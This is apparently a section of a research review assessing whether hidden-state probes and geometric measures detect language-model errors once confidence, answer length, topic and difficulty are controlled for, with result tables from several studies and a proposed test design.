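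### How much of a probe's signal is confidence

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, applied this control to the loss on individual tokens of Wikipedia text. Carmichael trained a linear probe on the residual stream at one layer to predict whether each token's loss is higher than expected from its output confidence and vector length, then measured the partial rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss, holding confidence and vector length constant.

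Across 14 models, these controls removed 60.3% of the raw correlation on average, with a range of 43.8 to 75.8%. GPT-2, which supplies many of the paper's examples, is at the favourable end of that range. Adding the entropy of the output probabilities as a third control removed still more:

| Controls | GPT-2 124M | Qwen2.5-7B | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Confidence and vector length | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
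| Confidence, vector length and entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.035 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, controlling for confidence, length and topic together removed 84% of the correlation. Confidence is only one number from the output distribution, so controlling for it alone overstates what the hidden state adds.

Carmichael also tested four statistics of GPT-2's activations that need no training. With confidence and length controlled for, their correlations with loss were between −0.110 and −0.002, compared with 0.282 for a trained probe at the same layer. Two of the four could not add anything beyond the controls, because one was vector length, which is itself a control, and the other was the sum of squared coordinates, which ranks tokens in the same order as length. The remaining two were the share of active coordinates and the entropy of the activations. None of the four describes a cloud of points, so the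 test doesn't cover effective rank or distance to a centroid.

Carmichael also found that the ten directions of greatest variance in GPT-2 contained only 3.7% of the probe's direction. The participation ratio depends mostly on high-variance directions, so it would largely miss whatever the probe detects.

### Differences between models

The signal that remained after the controls varied widely between models. Carmichael then added a stricter control, the prediction of a small network trained to estimate the loss from the last layer's vector. A positive result after this control suggests that the middle layer holds information that the network could not extract from the last layer.

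| Model | Partial correlation | With the last-layer control |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.286 | 0.120 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.091 | 0.031 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.263 | 0.144 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.313 | 0.156 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.093 | −0.002 |

The last-layer control may be too weak, because its network learns to predict the whole loss, whereas the probe learns to predict only the part that confidence leaves unexplained. In GPT-2, which has 12 layers, the probe did almost as well at layer 11 (0.282) as at layer 8 (0.288). Much of the signal may therefore still be present near the output, where a network trained on the probe's target could detect it.

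Carmichael attributes the differences to the models' configuration and training. The two low-scoring Pythia models both have 24 layers and 16 attention heads, and a third run with that configuration also scored low, at 0.100. The six other sizes scored 0.21 to 0.38. A permutation test across the eight sizes gives p = 0.036, or 1 in 28, which is the chance that a given pair would score lowest. But Pythia has another pair with matching numbers of layers and heads, the 2.8B and 6.9B models, so the chance that either matching pair would score lowest is 2 in 28, or 7%.

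The signal also fluctuated during training. Pythia-1.4B scored 0.314 after 1,000 steps, 0.113 after 32,000, 0.214 after 64,000 and 0.106 at the end. Scores vary so much that the final checkpoint alone is weak evidence about a configuration. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B have the same number of layers, heads and dimensions, so configuration alone cannot explain the difference between their scores.

### What "one in eight" means

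According to Carmichael's abstract, the probe catches about one in eight of the confident errors that confidence monitoring misses, when each monitor flags 20% of cases. The tables instead divide the errors that only the probe flagged by all errors, including those that confidence monitoring caught.

On ordinary text, Carmichael counts every token with above-median loss as an error, so half of all tokens are errors. When each monitor flagged 20% of tokens in GPT-2, 14.9% of all errors were caught by the probe but missed by confidence. Replacing the probe with random flagging would give 13.0%, because confidence catches about 35% of the errors and random flags would hit a fifth of the remaining 65%. The probe therefore caught about 23% of the errors that confidence missed, compared with 20% for random flagging. When each monitor flagged 10% of tokens, the probe alone caught 10.8% of all errors,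 compared with 8.1% for random flagging.

The figure of one in eight comes from question answering. In seven of nine combinations of model and question set, the errors that only the probe flagged made up 10.9 to 13.4% of the total. Carmichael did not calculate a random baseline for these tests, but a rough one can be estimated for the highest figure, which comes from Qwen2.5-7B on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The model got 40% of the questions wrong, so flagging 20% of them by confidence could catch anywhere from 20% of the errors (no better than chance) to 50% (if every flag were right). Flagging 20% of the questions at random would then add 10 to 16% of the errors, a range that includes the probe's 13.4%.

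Using two monitors also flags more answers. Confidence was more precise than the probe at every flag rate tested, so flagging more answers by confidence alone might work just as well. The probe did little better than chance on confidently stated falsehoods from TruthfulQA, with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.57 in three models.

### Measures that mostly count words

Text length can affect a geometric measure directly. In *Geometric Metrics and LLMs*, Yusupov, Antipina and colleagues (2026) tested eight measures on texts by people and language models. One was the Schatten norm, the p-th root of the sum of the token matrix's singular values, each raised to the power p. With p = 2, it equals the square root of the sum of the squared vector lengths. For groups A and B it is 15.5, and listing every point twice raises it to 21.9 without changing the shape of the cloud.

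The other measures were effective rank, the top component's share, the length of the mean unit vector and four estimates of intrinsic dimension. The researchers took the vectors from inside the feed-forward networks, not from the residual stream, and averaged each measure over all layers. They then regressed each measure on text length and kept the residuals.

In abstracts that models wrote from a title, the Schatten norm and MOM, an estimator of intrinsic dimension, had rank correlations above 0.7 with length. Regressing out length removed most of these two measures' ability to distinguish the models that wrote the texts. Effective rank and the top component's share distinguished them almost as well as before. The writing model accounted for 18% of the variance in effective rank before the correction and 16% after it, and for 8% of the variance in the top component's share both times.

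A classifier that used word count, perplexity, vocabulary and similar features was 69% accurate at identifying which of six models had written an abstract. Adding all eight geometric measures raised its accuracy to 78%. The Schatten norm made the largest single contribution, 5 percentage points. Because the classifier already had the word count, the norm must carry some information besides length in words.

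The results also depended on the model used to measure the texts. When three models measured the same human-written texts, differences between the measuring models accounted for 88 to 97% of the variance. This would matter little to someone who always uses the same measuring model if every model ranked texts the same way, but the rankings differed to some extent. Their rankings of the writing models had average correlations of 0.48 to 0.69 for MOM and only 0.20 to 0.30 for the Schatten norm.

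These results do not test error prediction, because the labels show which model wrote a text, not whether the text is correct. After correcting for length, no measure agreed consistently with standard measures of text quality. The clearest link was with vocabulary variety, which had a correlation of about 0.54 with two estimates of intrinsic dimension.

### Answer length as a rival detector

*The Illusion of Progress* compares error detectors with answer length alone. In two models, effective rank correlated with length at 0.76 and 0.80, and Eigenscore at 0.83 and 0.89. The table gives average AUROC on three question sets when the prompt includes example answers and a language model judges correctness.

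| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.678 | 0.697 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length between samples | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |

In each model, at least one length score predicted errors better than both geometric measures. This is a strong reason to doubt that geometry adds much, but it isn't proof, because two detectors with the same AUROC can catch different errors. Settling the question would require testing whether length and geometry together predict errors better than length alone.

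Length causes a worse problem when it also affects the labels. ROUGE scored every answer longer than 100 tokens below the threshold for correctness, whether or not the answer was right. Any detector that responds to length then appears to detect errors. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) explains that when labels and detectors both depend on length, AUROC shifts consistently in favour of some methods, so a larger test set does not remove the bias.

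How well answer length predicts errors depends on the task. In *HalluCXR* (2026), which tests models that describe chest X-rays, length alone had an AUROC of 0.843, and adding confidence and two other features raised it only to 0.858. On narrow questions with short answers, its AUROC was 0.449, slightly below chance. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the error rate on one data set rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of answers to 85% in the longest. Even on that data set, length did not explain the performance of every detector.

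### Code that the model has not yet written

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) controlled for question length instead. Qwen3-4B attempted 444 programming tasks, and automatic tests checked whether its code worked. A logistic regression predicted the outcome from the vector at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

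| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hidden state | 0.881 |
| Hidden state with prompt length removed | 0.842 |
| Prompt length alone | 0.657 |

The middle row shows the result after regressing prompt length out of each of the 2,560 coordinates. Di Cicco used only the training tasks to fit this correction and choose the layer, so the test is sound in both respects. Prompt length explains only a small part of the result.

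The stated margin of error, ±0.010 for the middle row, is too narrow because it describes only the variation in the average over 50 random splits of the same 444 tasks. Treating the tasks as a sample from a larger population gives a margin of roughly ±0.04.

Difficulty is a more serious rival explanation than length. The tasks came in easy, medium and hard tiers, and the model solved 40% of them at the first attempt. If the tiers were equally large and the model solved 80% of the easy tasks, 30% of the medium ones and 10% of the hard ones, a detector that used only the tier would have an AUROC of 0.82, close to the corrected result. Di Cicco did not control for difficulty or for the model's confidence.

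In *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a probe predicted whether Qwen2.5-Coder's programs were correct with an AUROC of 0.677, while the probability of the generated code scored 0.703. For DiffuCoder, a model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right, the probe scored 0.842 and the better confidence measure scored 0.838. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) added question difficulty to a baseline of length and confidence. Against that baseline, hidden states from early in the model's reasoning added little when comparing answers to different questions, but they still helped distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. Because answers to the same question share its difficulty, the second result is better evidence of a signal about the answer itself.

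### Topic and the wording of the question

Differences between subjects can hide a signal, as in Yeats and colleagues' pooled results, or create one, as they may have done in the dispersion experiment on MMLU. A classifier given only the question can be used to measure how well topic alone predicts errors.

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) compared a centroid method with a baseline classifier trained on a separate model's numerical summary of each question. The centroid method applied the nearest-centroid rule to the vector at the end of the question, using centroids from trivia questions. On new trivia questions, the baseline was slightly better. The centroid method beat the best baseline by 0.05 to 0.18 in AUROC on questions about where cities are located, and by 0.10 to 0.22 on questions about birth years. Neither method worked well on GSM8K,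 a set of math word problems.

The gains on new topics are good evidence that the hidden state contains information beyond the topic. The baselines included the model's stated confidence but not its token probabilities, so some of the gains may still reflect confidence that those probabilities would capture.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) used stronger baselines based on the question's words, length, subject and expected difficulty. For Qwen3-1.7B on Kazei's own question set, a probe predicted correctness only 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best baseline, and it did 2.5 points worse on questions about obscure facts. But for Llama-3.2-3B on two other question sets, the gain was 21 to 25 points.

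That seems to conflict with Carmichael, who found almost no signal in Llama-3.2-3B. But Kazei controlled for the question, while Carmichael controlled for the output, so the hidden state may contain much information about correctness that is missing from the question but present in the output probabilities. Kazei also predicted the correctness of whole answers from an instruction-tuned model, whereas Carmichael predicted the loss on single tokens.

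### A fair test

A test that separates geometry from these simpler signals would have five steps:

1. Choose the measure, the cloud of points and the layer before seeing any test results.
2. Use the model's own answers, and label them by a criterion that does not depend on length.
3. Hold out whole topics or data sets instead of random questions.
4. Train a baseline on answer length, the text of the question and several measures of confidence, including entropy.
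5. Add the geometric score to the baseline, retrain, and report the change in AUROC on the held-out answers with a confidence interval.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, use a similar design but add a classifier trained on hidden states instead of a geometric score. They fixed the layer in advance at 70% of the model's depth. Their baseline combines the answer, its length and format, the prompt text, token probabilities and agreement between sampled answers. All their questions concern computer security, so the test does not cover other subjects.

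In one task, models had to name the official identifier of a security weakness or attack technique, and invented identifiers counted as errors. Adding hidden states to the baseline raised AUROC by only 0.002 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.004 for Llama-3.1-8B. There was little room for improvement, because the identifier alone detected Qwen's errors with an AUROC of 0.983. On multiple-choice questions, the gains were 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. Llama's gain fell to 0.039 (95% confidence interval 0.026 to 0.052) when the baseline also included the full text of its reply.

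The interval comes from a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly draws questions at random with replacement and calculates both detectors' AUROC on each draw to measure how much the difference varies. Pairing narrows the interval because many of the same answers are hard for both detectors, and that shared variation cancels in the difference. With 1,746 questions, the interval extends about 0.013 on either side of the estimate. Its width shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so distinguishing a gain of 0.004 from zero would take roughly 17,000 questions on a similar test.
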